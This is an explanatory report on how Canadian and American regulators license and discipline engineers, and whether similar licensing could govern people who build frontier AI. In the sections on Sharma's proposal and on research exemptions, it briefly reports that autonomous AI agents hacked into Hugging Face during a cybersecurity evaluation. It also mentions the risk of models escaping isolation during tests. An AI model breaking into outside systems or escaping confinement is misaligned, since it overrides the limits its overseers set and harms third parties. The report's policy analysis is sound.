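# Professional licensing and discipline for engineers who build frontier AI

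## How Canada licenses and disciplines engineers

In Canada, a person needs a licence from a provincial regulator to take responsibility for engineering work, and can lose it for misconduct or incompetence. A similar regime for the people who build the most capable AI models might change decisions that carry catastrophic risk, or it might mostly punish smaller misconduct.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the strongest of OpenAI's GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT. Only a handful of companies build them. A catastrophic-risk decision is a choice to train, use internally, release or keep running such a model when an error could cause mass harm. For example, a company makes one when it releases a model that could help a novice produce a biological weapon and relies on filters to block the dangerous requests.

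Canada is a useful test because its licences have legal force and its regulators do part of their work in public. The Government of Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990) prohibits practising professional engineering in Ontario without a licence, with some listed exceptions. The Act also gives the regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), its powers, and requires PEO's registrar to keep a register that anyone may inspect. For each disciplinary hearing that PEO has called since mid-December 2017, the register must include the penalty and the full decision with reasons, so outsiders can see what PEO punishes in practice. The province added that rule in a package of amendments which, according to PEO, also addressed problems that came to light after a shopping mall collapsed in Elliot Lake in 2012.

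At the end of 2025, the register of Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) held 91,456 full licences, which carry the title P.Eng. (professional engineer), according to PEO's *Annual Review 2025* (2026). PEO is one of twelve provincial and territorial engineering regulators. Together they counted 330,639 members at the end of 2024, according to the *Rapport national d'enquête sur les effectifs 2025* (2025) from Engineers Canada, their national body. The number of people is somewhat lower, because an engineer who works in three provinces needs three licences. In *The Path Towards a National Engineering Licence in Canada* (2026), the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, an advocacy group, reported that it could find no data on how many engineers hold more than one licence.

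The profession is self-regulating, which means that engineers largely run these regulators, with powers granted by a legislature. In Ontario, engineers elect between fifteen and twenty members of PEO's governing council. The provincial cabinet appoints another five to seven engineers and three to five people from outside the profession. The attorney general may review the council's activities, and the council's regulations need cabinet approval. Gregory Wowchuk, who chaired the council in 2025, complained in PEO's review that only 10.5 per cent of engineers vote, and called the meaning of self-regulation an unresolved issue. If AI engineers had a regulator on the same pattern, they would elect most of its council.

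### Licences, certificates and permission for models

PEO was founded on 14 June 1922. Two collapses of the Quebec Bridge during construction helped bring about its creation. The first, in 1907, killed 75 workers, and the second, in 1916, killed 13. Engineers also had motives other than public safety. Bigongiari and Sidsworth (2022), writing for PEO's centenary, describe engineers who resented that unskilled workers often earned more than they did, and who envied the pay and standing of surveyors, who had been licensed in Ontario since 1892.

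The 1922 law set up what people would now call a certification scheme. Joining the association was voluntary, and engineers who did not join could still design bridges, but only members could use the title "registered professional engineer". Ontario "closed" the profession in 1937 by making the licence compulsory. According to PEO, it did this after bridges and buildings designed by unskilled people had failed. The mining industry objected and won an exemption for mining engineers. They and chemical engineers did not need a licence until the late 1960s.

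The two arrangements are easy to confuse. A certificate tells a client or employer that its holder has met some standard, and a person without one can do the same work. A licence is legal permission, and a person who works without one commits an offence. Ontario still has something close to a certificate in the title "consulting engineer", which 777 engineers held at the end of 2025 and which adds nothing to what they may lawfully do. (The province also calls its firm permit, the licence that a company needs to sell engineering services to the public, a "certificate of authorization". Despite the name, it is compulsory.)

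Model licensing requires a company to get government permission to train or release a model. It licenses the activity and doesn't restrict who does the work. Medicine licenses both people and products, since a doctor needs a licence to prescribe and a new drug needs approval before any doctor can prescribe it. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a government that licenses models can stop a particular release even when everyone involved is competent and honest. A body that licenses people checks them when they enter the profession and can punish them after something goes wrong, but in between it depends on engineers' judgment and willingness to refuse. However, a personal licence, unlike a model licence, still applies when its holder changes employers.

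### What counts as engineering

Ontario requires a licence to practise professional engineering, which it defines by the kind of work a person does and what is at stake. The definition lists eight activities, among them designing, "evaluating", "reporting" and supervising. One of these counts as engineering if the person must apply "engineering principles" to do it and if it bears on protecting people's lives and health, property, the environment, economic interests or public welfare. Managing such work counts too, so a manager may be practising engineering without drawing or calculating anything. To prove that someone practised engineering, a prosecutor needs to show only one such act.

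This wording does not tie engineering to a particular technology. The 1922 law had a long list of works, from railways and cranes to steam engines and sewage, which the province dropped when it rewrote the Act in 1984. Read literally, the present definition could cover much of what happens at an AI company. Deciding whether a model is safe to release is an act of evaluating, and it plainly concerns life and public welfare. It is less clear whether that decision requires "engineering principles", a phrase the Act does not define. In PEO's *CEO/Registrar's Report* (2026), Jennifer Quaglietta, who heads the organisation, named machine learning among the fields that "pose a challenge to the existing definition" and announced a multi-year review of the Act.

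Several exceptions narrow the licensing requirement considerably. An unlicensed person may do engineering work if a licensed engineer takes responsibility for it, so one licence holder can cover a whole team. Buildings of up to three storeys and 600 square metres are generally exempt. The controversial "industrial exception" exempts engineering work on machinery that an employer uses in its own facilities to make its own products. In 2010 the legislature passed a clause to abolish this exception, but the government never brought the clause into force, and in 2016, as Bigongiari and Sidsworth recount, it announced that the exception would stay. According to OSPE, some federal works are also entirely outside provincial licensing.

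### Entry

An applicant for a full licence in Ontario must be at least eighteen and of good character. The registrar may refuse an applicant whose past conduct gives reasonable grounds to doubt that they will practise honestly and lawfully. Applicants also need a degree and experience, and must pass an examination.

An applicant needs a bachelor's degree in engineering or an equivalent education. An Engineers Canada board accredits undergraduate programs for the whole country, so a graduate of an accredited program can seek a licence in any province. Since 1 July 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 126/26* (2026) has required at least 24 months of engineering work after the degree, where PEO used to require 48. The applicant must also pass a competency-based assessment by giving evidence of a range of skills for validators and assessors to review, at least one of them a licensed engineer.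 OSPE supports the shorter period, arguing that the assessment measures competence rather than time served.

The examination for an Ontario engineering licence covers ethics, professional practice, engineering law and professional liability, according to Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO)'s *Annual Review 2025*. Since October 2025, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 238/25* (2025) has required people to pass it before they apply for a licence. PEO judges technical skill separately, from the applicant's degree and work record. Once licensed, engineers must keep up their training. In November 2025, PEO began suspending the licences of those who had not, starting with 21 people from a trial group of 100.

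A new regulator for AI engineers would have to decide which degrees to accept and who should judge applicants' experience when nobody yet holds a licence. Ontario had to decide how to judge experience in 1922, and it admitted without examination any resident who had practised for five years and applied within a year of the law's passage. This got the profession started quickly, but it also admitted the people whose work had prompted the law.

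### The code of ethics and the list of misconduct

Ontario's code of ethics, which PEO (2003) reprinted for its members, requires engineers to regard their duty to public welfare "as paramount". They must also act for each employer as "a faithful agent or trustee", keep the employer's technical and business information confidential, and expose dishonest or unethical conduct by other engineers before the proper tribunal.

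PEO cannot discipline an engineer solely for breaking the code of ethics. Self-regulating professions have tended to prefer broad, inspiring principles to detailed rules that a tribunal can enforce, according to Engineers Canada's *Guideline on the code of ethics* (2024). Ontario keeps its enforceable rules in a separate list, in PEO's *Professional Misconduct*. The list covers breaches of the Act and the regulations but excludes an action that is "solely a breach of the code of ethics". An engineer who puts the employer's interests ahead of the public's breaks the code, but faces discipline only if the same conduct also fits an entry on the list.

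Many of the listed types of misconduct are broad enough to apply to engineers who build frontier AI. They include negligence, which means falling below the standards of a reasonable and prudent engineer, and failing to make reasonable provision for the safety of people whom the work may affect. Engineers also commit misconduct if they take on work beyond their competence, or fail to correct or report a situation that they believe may endanger the public. They may not put their seal, the stamp and signature by which they take personal responsibility for a document, on work they have neither prepared nor checked. A catch-all entry covers conduct that the profession would reasonably regard as "disgraceful, dishonourable or unprofessional".

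One entry, which seems particularly relevant to large companies, applies when someone without technical authority overrules an engineer who is responsible for the technical adequacy of the work. The engineer must clearly explain the expected consequences to the employer, but the entry does not require the engineer to stop the work or resign. An AI engineer under the same rule could comply by warning the chief executive against a release, even if the release went ahead. The separate duty to correct or report a danger might still apply.

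Regulators generally distinguish unprofessional conduct, which breaches the profession's rules of behaviour, from unskilled practice, which is technical work below the standard of a competent engineer. In Ontario, however, negligence counts as professional misconduct, and PEO reserves "incompetence" for more serious cases. A finding of misconduct may therefore concern either a forged signature or a badly designed beam.

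### From complaint to penalty

Most of the disciplinary process depends on a written complaint, which any engineer or member of the public may file. The engineer complained about has at least two weeks to reply. A Complaints Committee examines the records and then refers the matter to discipline, declines to refer it, or takes some other action. It need not hold a hearing. A dissatisfied complainant can ask for a review of how the committee handled the complaint, but the reviewer may not consider the merits.

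PEO can act without a complaint. Its council may send an allegation directly to discipline, and the registrar may appoint an investigator on reasonable and probable grounds. The investigator can enter the engineer's business premises and examine documents, and a judge can authorise a search by force. Since 30 March 2026, failing to co-operate has itself been misconduct under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 79/26* (2026). Investigators must keep what they learn secret, but the registrar may disclose it if there are reasonable grounds to fear harm to people, property or the public welfare. At an AI company, most of the evidence about a dangerous model would be in internal files, so these powers could matter as much as any hearing.

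A panel of the Discipline Committee hears the cases that go forward. It must include an engineer with at least ten years' experience, another engineer whom the province has appointed or approved, and someone from outside the profession. PEO and the engineer are the only parties, and the panel accepts only evidence that a civil court would admit. The hearing is public unless the engineer asks to close it and the panel agrees, for instance because it might reveal matters of public security. A case about a dangerous AI model could well involve such matters. The panel decides by majority whether the engineer is guilty of misconduct or is incompetent. Incompetence means lacking so much knowledge, skill, judgment or regard for the public as to be unfit for the work, but a physical or mental condition can also support the finding. Either side may appeal to the Divisional Court. An order based on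 incompetence normally takes effect at once, even if there is an appeal, but an appeal normally delays an order based on misconduct.

The panel can revoke a licence or suspend it for up to 24 months. It can order courses, supervision or inspections, issue a reprimand, make the engineer pay PEO's costs, and impose a fine of up to $5,000. It must publish the name of anyone whose licence it suspends or revokes. After an engineer resigns, PEO can still discipline them for earlier conduct. A person who loses a licence may apply for a new one after two years.

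The fine is small compared with the penalty for unlicensed practice under the same Act, which allows a court to fine an unlicensed person who practises engineering up to $25,000 for a first offence. The most serious penalty for a licensed engineer is losing the right to work, but its effect depends on whether the engineer's job requires a licence. An engineer whose job falls under an exception, or outside the definition of engineering, can keep the job after losing the licence.

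## Proposals to license AI engineers, and who would need a licence

The most detailed proposal to license AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (*Washington University Law Review*, 2025), she argues that nobody in the United States should build commercial AI products without a licence, and that licensed engineers should write and enforce their profession's rules. Engineering bodies in the United States and Canada have also taken positions on AI, in much less detail. All of them have to settle who would need a licence, a question that caused trouble for earlier attempts to license software engineers.

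### Why Sharma starts with the engineer

Sharma traces harmful AI to decisions that engineers make while building it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, and hospitals used some of them. One review she cites tested 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use. She blames bad data, weak methods and the choice to sell unfinished tools to desperate hospitals.

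She distinguishes technical mistakes, which make a system inaccurate, from ethical ones, which make it illegitimate. Training a house-price model on data from Seattle and then using it in Oaxaca is a technical mistake. Training a chatbot on posts from 8chan, a web forum known for extremism, is an ethical one. She says engineers make such mistakes because they "either do not know how to, or are told not to, build better systems".

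Engineers' ignorance and pressure from their employers need different remedies. Degrees and exams can keep out people who don't understand statistics, but they do little to help a competent engineer whose manager wants the product next week. The companies that build frontier AI presumably employ few unqualified people, so Sharma's point about employers matters more for catastrophic risk. She writes that OpenAI's large competitors had similar technology before it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but held it back, partly because they feared its effects. Afterwards they released theirs too, and technology companies cut the teams responsible for safety and ethics.

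Sharma doubts that courts or government agencies could fix this alone. A plaintiff has to show a concrete injury and prove that an AI system caused it, even when the system's own developers cannot explain how it works. Agencies write rules slowly, cannot match the industry's pay, and listen too much to its lobbyists. She cites, as an example of a badly aimed rule, American and European provisions that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. No widely available model met the threshold when governments adopted it.

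Most of the harms in her article are everyday ones, such as discrimination, scams and chatbots that encourage self-harm. She mentions rogue AI agents only briefly, as a long-term threat. Gosier (2026) interviewed her for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* after autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She told Gosier that she had not expected rogue AI "to be this soon".

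### What her licence would involve

American professionals usually get their licences from a state, but Sharma wants a single federal board for AI engineers that includes engineers and members of the public. Applicants would have to show competence and hold a degree from an accredited program. Accredited programs would have to teach safety and ethics, which very few AI degrees now require. The board and professional associations would then write detailed standards, following the example of the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research and testing drafts in the field.

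Sharma's proposed disciplinary system resembles Ontario's. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for privacy violations, and a tribunal could impose a fine, a suspension or the loss of the licence. She would also let injured people sue engineers for malpractice. Courts would judge the engineer by "customary care", meaning practice that responsible experts in the field accept. According to Sharma, courts will not apply this standard to an unlicensed occupation. The standard would protect careful engineers from being judged in hindsight by a jury, but an engineer who fell below it could owe damages far above the $5,000 that a PEO panel can impose.

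Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give them a financial reason not to push engineers into risky work. Engineers could also refuse such work. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean neglecting them. Similarly, Meta could not force its engineers to open-source highly capable models if the profession prohibited it. The Meta case is Sharma's clearest example of how a licence could change a catastrophic-risk decision, but it works only if the profession has already adopted the rule and Meta cannot find someone without a licence to do the job.

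Sharma told Gosier that professional status would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign". She also said that creating a profession was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers would need places to meet and share what they know. Three years earlier, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) had put more emphasis on legislation, describing it as the first step.

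### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection is that executives decide what a company builds and when to release it. Sharma replies that hospital boards also set budgets and schedules, but cannot make decisions that would force doctors to commit malpractice. But a hospital needs many doctors every day, whereas a handful of people can release a trained model. An executive whose engineers refuse may need to find only a few others willing to risk their licences.

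Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has explored treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma considers this a reason to create a profession. She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that AI engineers could begin by prohibiting the worst practices.

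Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. On average, American states require cosmetologists to train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that this is a real danger and suggests that practising engineers should fill no more than half the seats on the board, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, should police it. The commission might even enforce the profession's standards. Engineers would then have much less power than they do in Ontario, where they fill most of the seats on PEO's council. This would make a cartel less likely but would also weaken her argument that experts should govern themselves.

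In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of the idea but wrote that "it never seemed feasible". He did not give reasons, but his readers offered many. One pointed out that doctors and lawyers are visible in their communities, while AI developers cluster in a few places, can work without meeting the public, and may have incentives to work in secret.

### What the engineering bodies want

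The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States and lobbies for licensing laws. It says people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This goes further than Sharma's proposal in some ways, because it includes people who deploy and oversee AI and is not limited to commercial products.

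NSPE does not define "direct impact". It lists energy, water, healthcare, transportation and infrastructure as critical fields, so software that controls a dam would presumably qualify. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because it might cause a disaster only by helping a user who intends to cause one. NSPE also does not specify which body would issue the licences or what applicants would have to know.

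Canada's regulators have been more cautious. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* sets out their shared position that anyone who uses AI as a tool to practise engineering needs a licence, and that the engineer is responsible for verifying what the tool produces. The regulators also oversee engineers who develop such tools. But Engineers Canada does not ask for all AI developers to be licensed. It wants "competent and professional people", "including engineers", to manage the technology, and asks the federal government for rules on human oversight and safety that also allow for economic growth.

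Engineers Canada has also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do engineering without human help. It says AGI's output "cannot be relied upon" because a licensed human must do all engineering work. This argument rests on the law, so it would apply even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the human.

Others want to license the models instead of the engineers. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Under such a system, a government would not need to decide which employees count as engineers.

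### Software engineers and the American licence

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, according to NSPE (2018). It had no software engineering exam, so it licensed applicants based on their experience. Applicants needed nine references and sixteen years of engineering work, according to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*. Twelve years were enough with an accredited bachelor's degree, and six with a doctorate.

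The Texas licensing board asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an exam. The ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too involved in promoting licences.

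The ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software, the kind whose failure can kill people, and it unanimously opposed licensing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired it, gave the reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Some of the reasons concerned the American licensing exams of the time. Every candidate had to sit an eight-hour exam that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The exam body used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Updating an exam typically took three years. A new regulator for AI engineers could avoid most of these problems.

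Other objections would be harder to avoid. Experts had not agreed on what an engineer needed to know to build safety-critical software. Employers needed more programmers than they could find, so a test that excluded many programmers would be unacceptable, but an easy test would do little for safety. Knight and Leveson also feared the malpractice suits that Sharma wants. American courts had rejected such suits against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. If it became one, juries and insurance companies might decide what counted as good engineering. Sharma expects the opposite, because under customary care a jury would have to defer to experts. That may be true where experts agree, but in a field with few settled standards a jury would have less to defer to.

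Supporters of licensing, including the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas engineering board and two IEEE bodies, developed a licensing exam for software engineers that was first offered in 2013. NCEES, the national council that runs the American licensing exams, counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, and 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES rules require a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to end the exam after April 2019.

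These numbers are weak evidence about the quality of the exam. Most software engineers had no legal need for a licence, and Knight and Leveson had predicted that engineers in that position would see little benefit in getting one voluntarily. An optional licence for AI engineers would probably also attract few applicants unless employers or customers demanded it.

### Alberta frees a job title

Canada brought software into its existing system by accrediting three software engineering degrees in June 2001, according to Black Marble. Canada's biggest dispute was over job titles. APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, asked a court to stop two companies from calling unlicensed employees "software engineers". The companies were Jobber, an Edmonton maker of invoicing software, and iStock, a stock-image company owned by Getty Images. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) reports that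 Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the province, and that a technology lobby group complained to the premier that the rule made hiring harder.

Alberta's government sided with the companies and introduced Bill 7 on 6 November 2023, which lets anyone use the title "software engineer". Three days later, before the bill had become law, the court rejected APEGA's request. It held that technology employees who used the title were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*. APEGA (2023) appealed, fearing that the ruling would let unlicensed people call themselves engineers of any kind. The appeal court found that the new law had made the case moot. According to APEGA (2024), the court also found that some of the judge's comments were not essential to the decision and set no precedent.

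Under Bill 7, people who use the exempted title still need a licence to practise engineering, and only licensed engineers may call themselves "Professional Engineer" or "P.Eng.", according to CBA Alberta's *Bill 7*. The government can extend the exemption to related job titles in the technology industry, according to APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023), so it could one day cover "AI engineer".

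Ontario has kept its restriction. In April 2024 the co-founder of Secoda, a Toronto data management company, revealed that Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) had given the company fifteen days to remove "engineer" titles from its website. PEO said such titles mislead the public into thinking that the employees are accountable to a regulator. The attorney general's office said it was not considering a change like Alberta's.

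A rule about titles would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because a company can comply by renaming its jobs. The Alberta dispute is more useful as an example of what happens when a regulator confronts an industry that a province wants to keep. A frontier AI company could make the same threat Jobber did, with far more investment at stake.

### The exemption for company employees

Nearly all American states exempt engineers employed in industry or by the federal government from licensing, according to Knight and Leveson. A licence is usually compulsory only for engineers who sell their services directly to the public, or who design things such as roads and buildings that need a state agency's approval. Even then, only the person who authorises the design has to hold one. This helps explain why, in 2001, about 40 per cent of civil engineers had a licence but only 10 per cent of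 electrical engineers did.

Virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software was therefore exempt. The same rule would exempt almost everyone who builds frontier AI in the United States. A state could add AI to its list of engineering disciplines and create an exam without requiring any OpenAI employee to take it. Sharma's proposal would need a statute that overrides the exemption.

Ontario's industrial exception is narrower and covers only work on a company's own production machinery. At an AI company in Toronto, it might exempt the people who maintain the computers that train the models. It would not clearly exempt someone who designs a model for sale, because the model is the product. But if the company used a model internally to help build the next one, its lawyers could argue that the model was production machinery. The exception might then cover some of the riskiest uses of a model,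 long before its public release.

### Which jobs would count

Companies that build frontier AI divide the work among many teams. Pretraining teams run the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Evaluation teams test what the model can do, including whether it could help with an attack. Safety teams train it to refuse dangerous requests and build systems to monitor it. Security teams guard it against theft and keep it confined during tests, and infrastructure teams run the computers. Knight and Leveson considered a similar range of jobs in ordinary software, from designers and coders to testers and project managers, and concluded that licensing them all would be impractical.

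Evaluation is perhaps the easiest of these jobs to fit into Ontario's definition of engineering, which mentions "evaluating" and "reporting". But Sharma is certain only that training a model would count, and leaves the licensing board to decide about testing models and compiling training data. Leaving out evaluators would be strange, since a company relies on their results when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

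Pretraining staff are harder to classify. They shape how capable, and so how dangerous, a model becomes, but at that stage nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do or how people will use it. They might argue that their work has no "direct impact on public safety", the test that NSPE proposes. Security and infrastructure staff could say that they don't build AI, but a model they fail to isolate during a test may reach systems outside the company. A definition based on building models would exclude them, while one based on danger to the public would probably include them. Safety staff who train the model would fall under either definition, but those who only build monitoring systems are a harder case.

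The number of people who need a licence also depends on what the licence is for. If the aim is to have someone to hold responsible, a few licence holders may be enough, since Ontario lets each of them take responsibility for a whole team. Sharma also wants ordinary engineers to be able to refuse unsafe orders, but an unlicensed researcher who refused would have no professional rule to point to. The protection she describes would therefore require something close to the broad licensing that Knight and Leveson thought impractical. As a compromise, she suggests that the board could create tiers of licence or let unlicensed people do some of the work, much as nurse practitioners now do some work that once required a doctor.

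### Research as practice

Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities from licensing. She compares their members to medical researchers, who do not practise medicine when they study a new treatment in a laboratory. The exemption would spare academics and hobbyists a large burden.

The distinction between research and product work is hard to apply at a frontier AI company, where the same people may do both. Sharma writes that after ChatGPT's release, "research labs merged with product factories overnight". Some of the most serious risks also arise before a product exists. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. If such a test counts as research, the people who ran it would not have needed a licence under her proposal. Companies would also have a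 reason to classify work as research whenever they could.

Ontario's definition applies to designing or evaluating something that affects public safety, whether or not anyone sells the result, provided that the work requires engineering principles. The old provincial law would therefore cover decisions about training and internal use better than Sharma's proposal, which she wrote specifically for AI.

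### When AI writes the code

Participants in the older debate about software assumed that people wrote it. If AI agents write most of the code, a licensing law has to focus on the people who direct the agents and check their work. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, compares these people to architects and the agents to carpenters. An architect can design a safe building without having laid a brick, but only after years of supervised work and a difficult exam. Bellack argues that AI makes such a system more necessary for software engineers, because a beginner with a team of agents can do far more damage than one who fixes small bugs by hand.

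AI may also make it harder to earn a licence. An applicant in Ontario needs engineering experience, and junior engineers have traditionally gained it by doing the simple tasks that companies can now give to AI agents. Architecture firms solve a similar problem by training their junior staff at a loss. A regulator might have to either require AI companies to do the same or accept experience in reviewing an agent's work.

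Engineers Canada says a licensed engineer must verify AI-generated work. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that people remain accountable, and that engineers must take responsibility for any risk left after testing. These duties are easy to write into law but difficult to carry out, because one engineer cannot read everything that dozens of agents produce in a day, and may have to rely on other AI systems to find the mistakes.

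*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing systems have "no vocabulary for what the credential asserts" when the work did not originate with the licence holder. It suggests that a regulator could instead certify or audit a particular way of working with AI, or make licence holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they were careful. Strict liability would give engineers a strong reason to check the work, but no individual could pay for a catastrophe. Auditing the process seems more realistic for a frontier model, although the regulator would then be supervising the company more than the engineer.

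### Work done somewhere else

Ontario's Act prohibits unlicensed practice in Ontario, and Engineers Canada likewise expects engineers to hold a licence in the province or territory where they are working. An engineer training a model in San Francisco is working in California, even if millions of Canadians later use the model. A government can refuse to approve a building's drawings unless a locally licensed engineer has authorised them, wherever the design team works, but a company that offers an AI model over the internet doesn't have to submit its design to a local building department.

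American states would have the same problem with one another. Large software projects often involve people in several states and customers in all of them, so Knight and Leveson considered it impractical to require a licence from each state. Sharma's federal licence would solve this within the United States but not beyond it. She told Gosier that China was producing models comparable to American ones, and that the United States would not slow down unless its competitors agreed to do so. A licence also would not stop anyone from downloading a model that unlicensed people had built abroad.

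A province could instead control local use, for example by requiring a licensed engineer to take responsibility before a hospital or power company installs an AI system. This might prevent a careless installation, but it would not affect the decision to train the model. Ontario could regulate that decision only if a company trained its models in the province, and the company might then leave, as Jobber threatened to leave Alberta.

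## How a complaint becomes a penalty

In 2025, people filed 124 complaints with Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), and its Discipline Committee issued five written decisions. Most complaints end long before a hearing. Whether the same process would work at an AI company depends largely on who would complain and how long a case would take.

### What happened to the complaints

The Complaints Committee, which screens allegations before any hearing, decided 93 complaints in 2025, most of them probably from earlier years. It took no action on 64, took some action short of a hearing on 19, and referred 10 to the Discipline Committee, according to PEO. It decided 31 fewer complaints than PEO received, so the backlog grew.

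PEO received about 1.4 complaints for every 1,000 P.Eng. licences and referred one case for roughly every 9,100 licences. At that rate, about one engineer in 230 would face a referral during a 40-year career. The true rates for individuals are slightly lower, because some complaints concern companies. At the end of the year, 6,403 companies held a firm permit.

The Complaints Committee decides whether to refer a case for discipline, not whether the engineer is guilty. *A review of the regulatory performance of Professional Engineers Ontario* (Cayton, 2019) describes the committee's internal guide, under which members ask whether the case warrants a referral and whether PEO has a reasonable prospect of proving it. They consider how serious the matter is, whether the engineer has done it before, and whether the engineer would learn the lesson without a hearing. If they decide against a referral,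 they can still send a letter of advice or call the engineer in for an interview. For more serious matters, they can negotiate a "voluntary undertaking", in which the engineer promises to take certain steps and avoids a hearing. Some of the 19 cases that ended in other action may therefore have been serious enough for discipline.

Only the complainant and the engineer see the Complaints Committee's decisions, so outsiders who want to know what PEO punishes have to rely mainly on the few cases that reach the Discipline Committee.

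In 2025 PEO took an average of 634 days to investigate a complaint, prepare the file for the committee and finish the paperwork after the decision, down from 751 days in 2024. The average does not include the time a case then spends in discipline. Under the Act, a complainant can ask for a review if the committee has not dealt with a complaint within 90 days. In 2018 the committee finished no complaints within 90 days, two in 90 to 180 days and 41 in more than 180 days.

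### The 2019 review

PEO's council commissioned the review in November 2018, partly because people inside and outside PEO worried that it was not focused enough on protecting the public. Harry Cayton, who led the review, had previously run the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees health regulators in the United Kingdom. The reviewers spent just over a week at PEO, where they read a small sample of complaint files, watched committees at work and interviewed staff and council members. They also received written comments from 38 people.

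They then assessed PEO against 22 standards, adapted from those for British health regulators and agreed with PEO in advance. PEO had to produce evidence of results, not just good policies. It fully met eight standards and partly met three. It fully met six of the eleven standards on complaints, discipline and enforcement, but only one of the seven on licensing.

The standards concern how a regulator works, and a regulator could meet all of them without making engineering safer. The sample of files was also small, but the most important findings about discipline came from the law and PEO's own statistics, so they don't depend much on the sample.

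One of these findings was that nobody at PEO could suspend a licence in an emergency. If investigators believed an engineer was about to cause a disaster, they could move the complaint to the front of the queue, but the engineer could keep working until a panel had heard the case. PEO could still warn others, because the province had given it a power in 2017 to disclose confidential information. Its deputy registrar had used that power to write to municipal building officials about situations that might be unsafe.

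Engineers also had no duty to answer PEO's investigators, and a significant number ignored them. The Complaints Committee decided some cases without hearing from the engineer. Cayton read five decisions not to refer a case, and all five led to some other action, such as a letter of advice. The review questioned how much good such a letter would do if the engineer had not bothered to reply to the investigator.

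Engineers who lost their cases could often stay anonymous. Of 19 discipline decisions that PEO published in its magazine in 2018 and early 2019, eight did not name the engineer. Most engineers asked for anonymity, and panels often agreed without any written criteria. Many of the people who gave evidence thought that it was very hard to lose a licence and that the Discipline Committee put engineers' interests ahead of the public's. Cayton did not know whether they were right. But members of the Complaints Committee worried enough about dismissals that they increasingly settled cases themselves.

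The average complaint took 343 days, and the fastest took 92. PEO's staff said that cases involving serious engineering problems, which needed expert reports, could take years. The cases that matter most for public safety were therefore likely among the slowest.

### What has changed since

PEO's council accepted the review in full. PEO's *Action Plan to Implement the Recommendations from the External Regulatory Performance Review* (2019) set out three years of work, including a more active approach to bringing its own complaints.

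Engineers in Ontario have had a duty to co-operate with investigators since March 2026. The duty took almost seven years to put in place, and the council of Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) approved it in September 2025. Engineers must also reply "promptly and completely" whenever PEO asks for a response, under the Government of Ontario's rule.

Anonymity is also less of a problem now that the public register must include full decisions. Continuing education was voluntary in 2019 but is now compulsory.

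But complaints took an average of 634 days in 2025, nearly twice the earlier average in the review, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same steps. PEO attributes its recent improvement to a review of its procedures, and has hired an analyst to look for patterns in complaints before they lead to harm.

Other changes are still pending. In November 2025 the council endorsed a separate process for engineers whose health affects their work. PEO has been consulting on its review of the Act and expects to plan changes over the next four years. Its summary of the consultation mentions wider oversight of engineering companies, but not a power to suspend licences in an emergency.

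### Alberta and Quebec

The Investigative Committee of APEGA, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, can already restrict or suspend a licence while a case is under way. APEGA reports that the committee did so three times in 2023 and not at all in 2024, so even a regulator with this emergency power may seldom use it.

Quebec's regulator, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (OIQ), gives most of the work on complaints to a "syndic", an engineer who investigates colleagues and prosecutes them before a disciplinary council. The Quebec figures below come from the OIQ's *Rapport annuel 25-26* (2026), and "complaints" in those figures are what the OIQ calls requests for investigation.

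| | PEO, 2025 | APEGA, 2025 | OIQ, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 124 | 127 | 398 |
| Cases sent to discipline | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| Decisions after a hearing | 5 | 5 | 30 |
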